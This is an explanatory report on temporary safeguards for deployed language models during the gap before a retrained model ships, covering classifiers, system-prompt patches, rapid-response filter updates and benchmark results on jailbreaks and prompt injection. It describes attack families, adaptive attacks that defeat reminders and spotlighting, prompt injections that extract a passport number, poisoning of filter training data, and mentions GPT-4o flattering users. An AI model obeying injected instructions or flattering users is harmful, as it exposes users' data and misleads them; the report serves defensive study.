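# Stopgap protections for a deployed language model while a retrained version is prepared

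## Between finding a failure and shipping a retrained model

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these models on their own servers and let the public use them through apps and programming interfaces. Some failures are discovered only after release. Someone may find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets it to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent, or the model may have a bad habit that testing missed. The developer can usually train the model to stop, but people keep using the faulty version in the meantime. The exposure window is the time between discovering a failure and releasing a model trained not to show it. A stopgap is a protection the developer adds around the deployed model to contain the failure during that window.

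### The layers of a hosted model

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training sets and that determine how the model responds to text. Safety training adjusts these weights to make refusals more likely where the developer wants them. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, written in ordinary language and placed before the user's words in every conversation. The model reads the prompt along with everything else, so rewording it changes the model's behaviour without changing the weights.

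An input classifier screens what goes into the main model, an output classifier screens what comes out, and each blocks what it scores as harmful. Both are separate models, generally far smaller than the one they protect. A guard model is a language model trained to do this screening. The outermost layer of protection consists of account controls, which determine who may use the model, how much they may use it, and what happens to someone who repeatedly triggers the classifiers.

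Developers divide the layers differently. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual accounts and trust-based access. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic lists classifiers, access controls, safety training and offline monitoring, which checks conversations after they have taken place. The layers can overlap. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to treat users differently when OpenAI has marked them as potentially high-risk, so part of the account layer is in the model's weights.

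Published test results often cover only one layer of protection. OpenAI notes that its GPT-5.5 safety tests cover only the model, and it expects fewer answers that violate policy in the product, where the other layers are also running.

### What a trained fix involves

To train a fix, the developer first collects conversations in which the failure appears, along with similar harmless ones in which the model should keep helping, and pairs them with good answers. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights so that it imitates those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

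Developers then have to test whether the failure has gone and whether anything else has got worse, which engineers call a regression. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. A candidate model goes through automated tests of ability and personality, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety tests that can block a launch, and finally a trial with a small share of real users. OpenAI also bundles many separately tested adjustments into each update, and had released five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year.

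Hard figures for the time this takes are scarce. Rich Barton-Cooper of the research programme MATS and Adam Gleave of the testing organisation FAR.AI complain that laboratories set their own timelines for safeguard updates. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, call for published time-to-fix statistics for each model. The best public measurement comes from an open model with 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts its post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, at about nine days:

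- Fine-tuning took about two days, of which some 12 hours went on evaluation, merging and confirming the result.
- A round of training on preferred and rejected answers needed about 18 hours per run, but an unstable computing cluster stretched it over several days.
- Reinforcement learning took about five days, at least one of them lost to stability problems.

The team then continued reinforcement learning for another 21 days to produce version 3.1. All of this was general training, not the repair of a safety failure, so it gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate of how long such a repair would take. A narrow correction might need less computing, but a commercial model with a very large number of users needs more testing.

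Diagnosing a failure can take longer than training a model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a model habit of mentioning goblins, which the company first saw clearly in November 2025. OpenAI connected the habit to a faulty reward only after launching GPT-5.4, around March 2026. By then GPT-5.5 was already training on data that contained the habit, so OpenAI fell back on a written instruction.

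Developers can update the other layers faster than the model because each change affects less. All of the model's answers come from the same weights, so an adjustment aimed at one topic can change behaviour on any other, and the developer has to recheck all of it. A classifier has one narrow job. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives 30 to 40 minutes to create an updated classifier and one to two hours to evaluate it, with a further delay, sometimes of days, before it reaches production. Anthropic's working estimate for the whole repair is therefore 1 to 10 days in many cases, with most of that time apparently spent on steps other than training.

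*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pace at Sangfor, a security company in China that updates a small guard model of 1.7 billion parameters. People spend about two hours confirming a new threat, then software generates training examples (five hours), checks them (three) and retrains the guard (six). The total is 16 hours, or 24 if the guard needs a second, corrective round, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. The new guard must still pass a regression test before release, which requires it to do well on the new threat without losing more than five points on any earlier one.

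Editing a system prompt is even faster. On a Sunday in April 2025, OpenAI concluded that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and changed the prompt that night.

### The available stopgaps

A system-prompt patch is a change to the model's standing instructions meant to correct a known failure, such as telling it to avoid a certain habit. The patch costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately. However, it works only to the extent that the model follows it, and an attacker can write text that counteracts it.

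A classifier can block harmful requests regardless of how the main model would respond to them. A developer can put one in front of a model that has none, or retrain an existing one to cover the new failure. Classifiers also block some harmless requests.

Rapid response means updating a filter soon after seeing a few examples of a new attack, so that it blocks the whole family of related attacks. The developer has a language model write many variants of the observed attack and trains the filter on them. The method depends on someone noticing the attack and on later attacks being similar to it.

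Usage limits restrict who can have an account or how many requests an account can send, regardless of what the requests contain. They slow down an attacker who needs many tries but do little against a technique that works the first time.

Three other measures change which model answers. Rollback replaces a faulty version with the previous one, which took about 24 hours for GPT-4o. Fallback sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Withdrawal takes the model offline. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a withdrawal that lasted 19 days after a US export-control order.

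### Thresholds and false positives

A classifier gives each text a score, for example between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be harmful, and the system blocks any text that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the developer. The choice of threshold matters because, in practice, the scores of attacks and harmless requests overlap. For example, a nurse asking about an overdose and a poisoner may use much the same words.

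In a hypothetical example, a service receives a million harmless requests and 1,000 attacks. With the threshold at 0.8, the classifier catches 90% of the attacks and blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests. That leaves 100 missed attacks and 1,000 false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.5, the classifier catches 98% of the attacks but blocks 1% of the harmless requests, so it misses 20 attacks and produces 10,000 false positives. Because harmless requests far outnumber attacks, a small increase in the percentage blocked affects many more people.

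Imposing a broad block is much quicker than developing a precise one. Anthropic openly sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In biology it went further and blocked almost everything at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how staff then narrowed the block over several weeks. They rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, generated new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing.

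That episode also shows that retraining a classifier can reduce both kinds of error, whereas moving its threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Sangfor's original guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests framed as role-play, but it also blocked 66.9% of harmless role-play requests. Ming and colleagues found that after retraining, the guard caught 97.7% of the harmful requests and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

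Any claim that a filter now stops more attacks should be reported with the filter's false-positive rate. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) reset their fine-tuned guard's threshold after each update to keep the refusal rate the same. In one of Anthropic's own trials, however, retraining against observed jailbreaks raised the false-positive rate on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

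### Attackers, habits and underlying weaknesses

GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins were habits that no one was trying to preserve. An instruction that suppresses such a habit will probably work about as well a few days later, because users don't change their requests to defeat it. Adaptive attackers, however, change their jailbreaks in response to the defence in place, so a filter's score on the day it ships measures its performance against earlier attacks. Success in suppressing a habit is therefore weak evidence that a stopgap will keep blocking jailbreaks.

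Blocking an exploit also closes only one route to the forbidden behaviour, without removing the weakness that made it possible. After a repeated-word attack drew memorised training text out of ChatGPT, a filter could stop that request, but the memorised text was still in the weights. Likewise, the classifier that Anthropic trained after the Fable 5 report blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only that technique.

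Barton-Cooper and Gleave's dispute with Google is largely about this difference between fixing a weakness and blocking an exploit. Google says that fixing jailbreaks needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right if Google means the weakness and its critics mean the exploit. Anthropic plans for both, allowing 1 to 10 days to adjust a classifier, and weeks to months when an attack exposes a fundamental vulnerability that needs a new kind of defence.

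Retraining does not always remove the underlying weakness. In prompt injection, instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, divert it from its user's task. When internal testing found a new class of these attacks on OpenAI's browser agent, the company trained a new version of the model against them and strengthened the safeguards around it. Yet OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Releasing a retrained model ends users' exposure to the failure that prompted the retraining, but another failure may appear soon afterward.

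### Adding up the exposure

A simple sum helps in comparing stopgaps. Divide the exposure window into phases during which conditions stay roughly constant. For each phase, multiply the attempts per day by the attack success rate (the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden behaviour) and by the number of days, then add the results:

successes = Σ (attempts per day × success rate × days)

In an invented case, attackers make 1,000 attempts a day, half of them succeed, and the retrained model ships in 30 days. Without a stopgap, 1,000 × 0.5 × 30 = 15,000 attempts succeed. In a second version of the case, the developer ships a filter after two days that cuts the success rate to 2%. Attackers get round the filter on day 9, and the developer repairs it by the start of day 10.

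| Phase | Days | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter (days 1–2) | 2 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Filter working (days 3–8) | 6 | 2% | 120 |
| Filter bypassed (day 9) | 1 | 50% | 500 |
| Filter repaired (days 10–30) | 21 | 2% | 420 |
| Total | 30 | | 2,040 |

The stopgap prevents about 86% of successful attacks, although attackers beat it within a week. In this example, the speed of the response matters more than the last percentage point of accuracy. Of the 2,040 attacks that still succeed, 1,500 occur during the three unprotected days, and even a flawless filter on the same timetable would not stop those. If repairing the stopgap took seven days instead of one, the total would rise to 4,920.

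Three unprotected days in 30 is a plausible assumption. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden requests. In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known ones to be available against its protected models for one day in every five to ten, or less. It based this forecast on red-team trials and confidence in its own repairs.

The sum starts at discovery, so it leaves out whatever attackers did before anyone noticed the failure. It treats the number of attempts as constant, but the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects the number of people trying to evade safeguards to grow during a deployment. It also leaves out the harmless requests that the filter blocks.

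It also treats all successes as equal. If an attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks, as in the weapons scenarios Anthropic plans for, a technique that works for a day may be of little use. But Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate when one answer is enough to cause serious harm. In that case, the 1,000 successes before the filter ships may already be too many.

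## Benchmark experiments: blocking an attack after seeing a few examples

Peng and colleagues proposed rapid response in November 2024, when attackers were publicly breaking new defences within hours of their release. Research on image recognition gave little reason to expect stronger defences, because a decade of work and thousands of papers had not made those systems reliably resistant to images altered to mislead them. The team therefore assumed that some jailbreaks would get through, and measured how well a developer could block an attack after seeing it work a few times.

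### How rapid response works

The method has five steps:

1. The developer finds a jailbreak that has worked.
2. A language model writes many imitations of it, applying the same strategy to other forbidden requests. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation.
3. The developer trains or adjusts a filter on the original attack, the imitations and a large set of harmless queries.
4. The developer sets the filter's threshold so that it refuses about as many requests as before.
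5. The developer deploys the filter and starts again with the next jailbreak.

A single observed attack combines a trick with a topic. A filter trained on it alone could block the topic, or only the exact wording. The imitations repeat the trick across many topics, so the trick becomes the most reliable sign of an attack. The harmless queries are included to keep the filter from blocking nearly everything.

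In the experiments, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 generated 1,000 attempted imitations of each family of attacks. Some of these failed. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but came out as a request for how to build an emergency alarm from household materials. If such texts are labelled as attacks in the training data, the filter may learn to block harmless requests.

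### One example from each family

The team's benchmark, RapidResponseBench, contains six families of published attacks, including automated rewriting of a request, gradual persuasion over several turns, encoding, and disguise as some other task. Each family has a standard version and a variant that is left out of the filter's training. Some variants add a layer of disguise, while others swap one disguise for another or use a longer prompt. The team drew the forbidden requests from AdvBench, a public list, using 100 for training, another 100 for testing the standard attacks and a third 100 for testing the variants.

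The targets were GPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Each used Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter guard model from Meta, as its input classifier. Another language model judged whether an attack had obtained a harmful answer. Tests on WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT, measured how the defences affected ordinary users.

The benchmark compares five ways of responding to an observed attack:

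| Defence | What the developer adds | Effect on unseen variants |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | Text patterns that match the attack and its imitations; the system blocks any request that fits one | Much weaker than on the standard attacks |
| Fine-tuned guard | Further training for Llama Guard 2 on attacks and harmless queries | Somewhat weaker, but still the best of the five |
| Embedding classifier | A simple statistical classifier that works on embeddings, lists of numbers representing each prompt's content | Much weaker |
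| Few-shot guard | The five most similar known attacks, shown to Llama Guard 2 beside each new request | Less of a drop than for patterns or embeddings |
| Defensive suffix | A reminder of the model's principles, attached to the user's request | Sometimes better than on the standard attacks |

With one example from each family, the fine-tuned guard cut the success rate of the standard attacks by 99.6% and that of the variants by 93.6%, averaged across the target models. These reductions are relative, so an attack that had worked half the time would now work 0.2% of the time in its standard form and 3.2% of the time as a variant. A modest change to an attack can therefore make it succeed 16 times as often.

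Regular expressions also cut the success rate of the standard attacks more than 15-fold after one example. Attacks from one family often share whole sentences, because the attacker keeps a template and changes only the request inside it, so one pattern can catch them all. Regular expressions were weaker on variants, probably because they match sequences of characters, such as "this phrase, then any text, then that phrase". A misspelling, a translation or a different code breaks the match even though the meaning stays the same.

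The team's method for producing the patterns may have made them even narrower. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had up to five attempts at each one, and the team rejected any pattern that matched a known harmless query. This favours patterns tied to unusual wording. A guard model has an advantage here because its original training covered many ways of writing the same thing.

Adding imitations of the observed attacks to the training data made the fine-tuned guard much more effective. Without any imitations, attacks got past it 12% of the time, averaged over standard attacks and variants. With 1,000 attempts at imitation per attack family, they got past it about 1.3% of the time. The team kept the amount of training text constant by repeating the observed attacks where imitations were lacking, so the improvement came from variety. Using a more capable model to write the imitations helped less. Replacing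 the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut successful attacks on the guard by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven across the models in between.

More imitations roughly halved the attack success rate against regular expressions and the embedding classifier, but barely helped the defensive suffix. With no imitations, though, the suffix did better than both the guard and the regular expressions. So a developer who has just seen the first example might do best to start with a suffix and switch to the guard once it is ready.

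All five defences made the system refuse more WildChat queries, though Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. The fine-tuned guard added the fewest refusals. It could still add some because the team had reset its threshold using the training data rather than new queries.

The evidence on harmless queries is weaker than the attack results. The harmless queries used for training and testing both came from WildChat, and the team acknowledges that the guard may have done well partly because it adapted to that dataset. Moderation tools had also removed inappropriate content from WildChat, so the result provides little evidence about borderline requests, where false positives are most likely.

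### How quickly a filter goes out of date

RapidResponseBench measures the response to one batch of attacks. Ming and colleagues point out that most public test sets stay fixed, so a guard can score well on them and still fail on later threats. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) arranges about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries by date, from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks initially and 5.5% nine months later.

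Weekly retraining largely prevented the decline. With the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless queries, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the period, while one that was never retrained missed 4%. Each week the current detector labelled the incoming prompts, and the team trained its successor on those labels as if they were correct. This worked as well as having people label everything.

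Training each new detector on the previous one's labels worked because the attacks changed slowly, so last week's detector still recognised most of this week's jailbreaks. The detector would label an entirely new technique harmless, and the next version would train on that error.

The data may also make the change look slower than it was. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks combined different forbidden requests with templates drawn at random, weighted by popularity, from only 76 on one website. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it.

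### Spotting the first example

Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, even if it cannot do so while the model is answering. This is plausible because a later review can use slower and more expensive methods, including human readers. But the defender in the benchmark is given the successful attacks, whereas a real developer has to find them among many ordinary conversations.

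Piet and colleagues tested an active monitoring system for detecting universal jailbreaks. It starts with answers that a moderation tool flags as harmful. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it contains, and the system combines the jailbreak with ten other requests known to be harmful. If a test model's replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak.

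Active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks when it was allowed to flag 1% of harmless queries, while the weekly retrained detector missed 0.2%. However, active monitoring found some machine-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed. Piet's team suggests using it to alert human analysts to new threats, since its errors could spoil an automatic retraining loop.

A second approach is to look for prompts unlike anything in the guard's training data. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed it in *AdaptiveGuard* with Transurban, a toll-road operator that had built a customer-service assistant on a language model. They had found that an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests. When they disguised the requests in three ways, it caught only 50%, 20% and 12%.

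Their own guard is a version of GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with 137 million parameters. The model's inner layers turn each prompt x into a list of numbers, f(x), which can be treated as a position in space. The team calculates the average position of safe training prompts and that of unsafe ones, and then measures how far a new prompt is from each:

d_c(x) = √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

Here μ_c is the average for class c (safe or unsafe), and Σ describes how training prompts spread around the averages. This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. In the best-performing setting, the system flags a prompt if the smaller of its two distances exceeds that of 99% of the training prompts. It then updates the guard on the flagged prompt, changing only a small set of added parameters.

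The system flagged 95.5% of the disguised attacks in a test covering ten attack types, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. For each type, Yang and colleagues then updated the guard on flagged examples one at a time and tested it on 50 other examples. It reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, each taking 0.6 seconds, although the slowest type needed 38. Llama Guard needed a median of four. Attacks built on fixed templates were the quickest to learn, and those that relied on encoding or translation took longer.

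These speeds come from a favourable setting, because every prompt in the updates was a real jailbreak. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a harmless prompt looks unfamiliar. Such prompts could be common, because the guard's ordinary training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters and many people write longer ones.

Nor do the reported scores settle how many harmless requests the updated guard blocks. On ordinary prompts it had a median F1 score of 85%. F1 combines precision, the share of blocked prompts that are really harmful, with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the guard blocks:

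F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The test contained 640 harmful prompts and 314 harmless ones. If F1 is calculated with harmful prompts as the class to detect, as is usual, a guard that blocked every prompt would have a precision of 67%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 80%. A guard could therefore score 85% while still blocking many harmless prompts.

### Adding examples to a library

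*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining by using a library of about 2,400 jailbreak prompts, 900 answers from jailbroken models and summaries of 30 research papers on attacks. One language model compares each request with the prompts and summaries, and another compares the main model's answer with the stored answers. If the second check catches something the first missed, the system adds the prompt to the library. It can also search for new datasets and papers on a schedule.

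With a full library, the system detected 93.9% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. But the library already contained prompts or papers covering several of the tested attack families, so the 93.9% largely measures detection of known attacks.

In a second experiment, closer to rapid response, Chang and colleagues emptied the library and let the system refill it only with attacks that the output check had caught. Detection at the input stage rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attack prompts from a mix of families. After a few examples, the system could detect almost all attacks with fixed templates. It did much worse when the attacker used a model to rewrite each prompt, because the attempts then resembled each other less. Regular expressions have the same limitation, but it is less severe here because the system matches by meaning. Generating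 imitations might have helped, but the system does not do this.

The library can grow only when the output check catches an attack. Among attacks that had obtained harmful answers, the full system's input check missed 13.7%, and the output check caught only 15.9% of those missed. The rest would not be added to the library, even though they are the attacks the system most needs to learn from.

The approach also adds delay, averaging 6.8 seconds for the input check and 3.6 for the output check, mostly spent waiting for outside models. A request that passes through both checks costs about $0.009. On 1,000 harmless prompts written by ChatGPT, the system blocked 16, while Llama Guard 4 blocked one. One of the blocked prompts, a request for a day's itinerary in Rome, resembled an entry in a public jailbreak collection that itself appeared to be an ordinary travel-planning prompt. A developer who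 fills a filter automatically from public collections will also import the labelling mistakes in them.

### Generating attacks in advance

Rapid response begins once an attack has succeeded. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to anticipate attacks by pairing a guard model with a program that keeps inventing them. The program starts with 50 attack strategies and builds up to 200 by collecting new ones, combining them and revising those that fail. In each of 20 rounds, it attacks the current guard, and the team then trains the guard on 500 texts that include the results.

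Only 50 of the 500 texts are harmful. The other 450 are harmless, and half of those carry the same kinds of disguise as the attacks. The disguised harmless texts are there so that the guard does not treat every odd-looking prompt as an attack. To test their value, Qi and colleagues removed them, and then removed all harmless training texts:

| Training data | Everyday reasoning questions let through | Harmless requests resembling harmful ones let through |
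|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 98.8% | 80.0% |
| No disguised harmless texts | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No harmless texts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

Both reduced versions also caught more harmful prompts than the full version. The guard that blocked three quarters of the borderline harmless requests would have looked best on the attack results alone. Even the full version blocked a fifth of those requests, although it let through nearly all the standard exam-type questions in six other test sets.

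Across nine sets of harmful prompts, the finished guard caught 95.0% on average, compared with 84.7% for Qwen3Guard, the model it started from. Training on an equally large set of attacks prepared in advance gave 89.6%. The extra 5.4 points came from repeatedly attacking the latest version of the guard and training on what those attacks revealed.

Qi and colleagues also kept some attack families out of training. RapidResponseBench has no such test, because the defender sees at least one example from every family. Unfamiliar attacks got past the first saved version of the guard 54% of the time and past the last version 26% of the time, so advance training roughly halved their success. With one example per family, Peng and colleagues cut the success of variants by 93.6%. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that seeing a real example still helps a great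 deal. A developer could use both methods, training in advance to make the first breach less likely and responding rapidly when one occurs.

Each time a guard is trained on a new threat, its detection of older ones can weaken, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. DARWIN's later guards, however, resisted earlier attacks better than their predecessors had. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) proposes training a separate guard for each new threat and leaving the existing guards unchanged. Developers then need to update only the router, the component that decides which guard examines a request. This avoids weakening the older guards, but a harmful request sent to the wrong guard could still get through.

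### Tests without an opponent

The researchers wrote the RapidResponseBench variants before any of the filters existed. The variants show how far a filter's protection extends beyond the examples it has seen, but nobody studied the new filters to find a way around them. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know which rapid-response method a developer uses may be able to exploit its peculiarities.

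DARWIN gives some idea of what an attacker who adapts to the defense can do. Its attack program, with 150 strategies and up to 60 queries per request, got past an early version of the guard 84% of the time. That version had trained only against the program's earlier attacks.

Chang and colleagues tested a limited form of adaptation by having a model reword 1,440 attack prompts to make them less similar to the entries in the library. Of these, 232 escaped the similarity search, but only 48 passed the complete input check and 20 obtained a harmful answer. This success rate of 1.4% was lower than the original prompts' 4.9%, perhaps because rewording damaged the attacks. The rewording targeted only the similarity search, so an attacker who adjusted prompts against the whole system might do better.

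An attacker may also interfere with the updates. *Rapid Poison* describes prompt injections that reach the model writing the imitations and corrupt the filter's training data. The updated filter then blocks harmless requests that have a feature chosen by the attacker, or lets certain jailbreaks through. Developers who automate the whole cycle therefore need to check the generated examples as well as the finished filter.

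### When rapid response is enough

Peng and colleagues write that rapid response could limit real misuse only if the developer finds a jailbreak before malicious users have done much with it. They recommend monitoring for jailbreaks and rewarding people who report them. They expect both measures to work better if most people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users.

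The developer must also deploy the new filter quickly, which requires agreed procedures and largely automatic testing and release. RapidResponseBench measures how many examples a defence needs, but not the time spent finding them and approving and deploying the change. With 1,000 attempts a day, half of them successful as in the earlier example, a filter that cuts successes by 99.6% lets through two a day, and one that cuts them by 93.6% lets through 32. The better filter prevents 30 more successes a day, so it would take nearly 17 days to make up for a one-day delay in deploying it, which allows about 500.

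The filter also has to handle new versions of an attack. For this, the benchmark evidence favours a fine-tuned guard and plenty of compute for generating imitations of the attack.

The last condition, which the developer can do little to change, is that harm builds up over many exchanges instead of following from a single answer. It also helps if people try a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to repeat a swear word, before using it for anything dangerous, because the developer may then see the technique before it does much damage.

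## Experiments on safety instructions and filters when the attacker adapts

Rapid response requires a working attack to learn from and a filter to update. A developer who has neither can still add a one-sentence safety instruction to the system prompt within minutes. Several research teams have tested such instructions, alongside filters, against adaptive attackers. Most of the tests use prompt injection, where success is easy to verify by checking whether the model sent out the private data.

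### How a safety instruction works

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one sequence of text. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) that only special markers separate the system prompt from the user's message and from material the model fetches, such as a web page. The model processes all three in the same way, so a safety instruction is just more text competing with whatever an attacker writes.

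The developer's text has an advantage because models are trained to prioritize it. OpenAI trains its models on an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user's message and both outrank fetched material. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026). But the model has learned this ranking from examples and may misapply it to text that resembles none of them.

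Safety instructions take several forms:

- A reminder tells the model to behave responsibly. It usually surrounds the user's message, although the defensive suffix in RapidResponseBench comes only after it.
- Spotlighting marks the untrusted text with special symbols and tells the model not to obey instructions inside them.
- Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the task last.
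- An optimised prompt comes from a program that tries many wordings against a collection of attacks and keeps the one that blocks the most.

### Reminders against fixed attacks

Early results were encouraging. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) combined 58 public jailbreaks with 10 harmful requests and put a reminder before and after each message. The attack success rate fell from 67.2% to 19.3% on the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, and from 20.0% to 4.7% on GPT-4. On Vicuna, an open model trained with little emphasis on safety, the rate fell only from 86.7% to 69.6%. Xie and colleagues conclude that reminders help only if the model has already learned the values they refer to.

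The reminder had small side effects. ChatGPT's scores on 12 standard language tasks mostly changed by less than two points. But its score for judging whether one sentence implies another fell from 72.9% to 69.0%, perhaps because it chose the cautious "neutral" answer more often. ChatGPT also talked more about being a responsible AI.

Xie and colleagues tried two handwritten attacks designed to cancel the reminder, and neither did much better than the original attacks, but two attempts are a weak test. *All in How You Ask for It* (2024) reports that on GPT-3.5 the same reminder cut the success rate of known handwritten jailbreaks from 51.3% to 35.9%, but was much less effective against requests reworded by a language model. The reminder may have worked better on the handwritten jailbreaks because their language was distinctive, whereas the reworded requests looked more ordinary.

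The reminder also worked poorly on diffusion language models, a newer kind of model that fills gaps in a text instead of writing it from left to right. *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates* (2026) covers three of them. With the reminder in place, a new attack still succeeded about 70% of the time on one set of harmful requests. On another set, it succeeded more often than without the reminder.

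### Eight defences on Gemini 2.0

In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran a harder test, in which the attacker could practise against each defence. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash access to a simulated calendar and a conversation containing the user's passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise a meeting invitation containing the attacker's hidden instructions. The attack succeeded if Gemini copied the passport number into the shared calendar event.

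Three automated attack programs searched for hidden text that would work in many different conversations. Without any defence, each program's best text worked in between 96.8% and 100% of new conversations. Across the study's scenarios, developing a highly successful attack on the undefended model cost less than $10.

The team first developed attacks against the undefended model and tried them unchanged on each defence. It then ran the three programs again with each defence in place, so they could adapt to it. The table shows the highest success rate any of them reached.

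| Defence | What it does | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Describes prompt injection, with examples, before the model reads the invitation | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks the invitation as untrusted | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the invitation | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the model, after the invitation, not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
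| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that a language model finds improbable | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack has occurred | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Has another model check whether the response obeys instructions in the invitation | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| User-instruction classifier | Has another model check whether the response fits the user's request, without showing it the invitation | 0.4% | 3.0% |

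The highest success rates alone understate the effect of adapting. One program's success rate against spotlighting rose from 18.0% to 82.4% with adaptation. The adaptive attack did at least as well as the fixed one in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and program.

Adaptive attacks did worse than the older text against the perplexity filter and the retrieved-data classifier. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defences gave the search programs poor feedback about which changes were helping. An attacker can use the older text if it works better, so the higher figures, 99.8% and 68.2%, more accurately reflect the risk.

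The Warning held up far better than the examples in the prompt. Shi and colleagues point to its position after the untrusted text to explain this, but its content may matter as much, because it forbids what this attacker wanted. The effect of position also varies. On ChatGPT, Xie's team found that a reminder worked better before the user's message than after it, and that using both worked best.

The user-instruction classifier was the strongest defence. It doesn't receive the attacker's text directly, so the attacker can influence it only through the main model's response. In this test, an attack also produces a response that is easy to spot, because a request for a summary doesn't require Gemini to edit the calendar.

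Both strong defences are unusually well suited to this scenario, and Shi and colleagues warn that the defences may do worse against attacks that chain several actions together. The Warning would also hinder a user who wants the assistant to send a passport number to a travel agent.

Even a low success rate can matter when the attacker has many targets. Under the test's conditions, an attacker who sent the best invitation to 1,000 users protected by the Warning would obtain about 108 passport numbers.

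A defence that worked on one model version may fail on the next. In earlier tests on Gemini 1.5 Flash, spotlighting cut the success rate of fixed attacks from over 80% to 3% or less. Those tests used email instead of a calendar, so they are only roughly comparable with the Gemini 2.0 tests, but Shi and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation for every new model. In the earlier tests, the retrieved-data classifier also interfered heavily with ordinary use, flagging 82.1% of summaries of emails that contained no attack. It may have done so because the emails were spam and the classifier had previously learned to detect objectionable content.

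### What retraining added

Google DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 to resist these attacks through adversarial fine-tuning. The team generated thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a response in which the model ignored the hidden instructions and finished the user's task. It produced these responses with the two best stopgaps, running the model with the Warning in place and using the user-instruction classifier to discard any failures.

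Against old attacks, the improvement looked dramatic. A set of 1,799 prompts that had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. When the attack programs could adapt to the new model, the gains were smaller:

| Scenario and style of attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, ordinary language (best program) | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, random-looking text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
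| Calendar, ordinary language (best program) | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, random-looking text | 98.6% | 0% |

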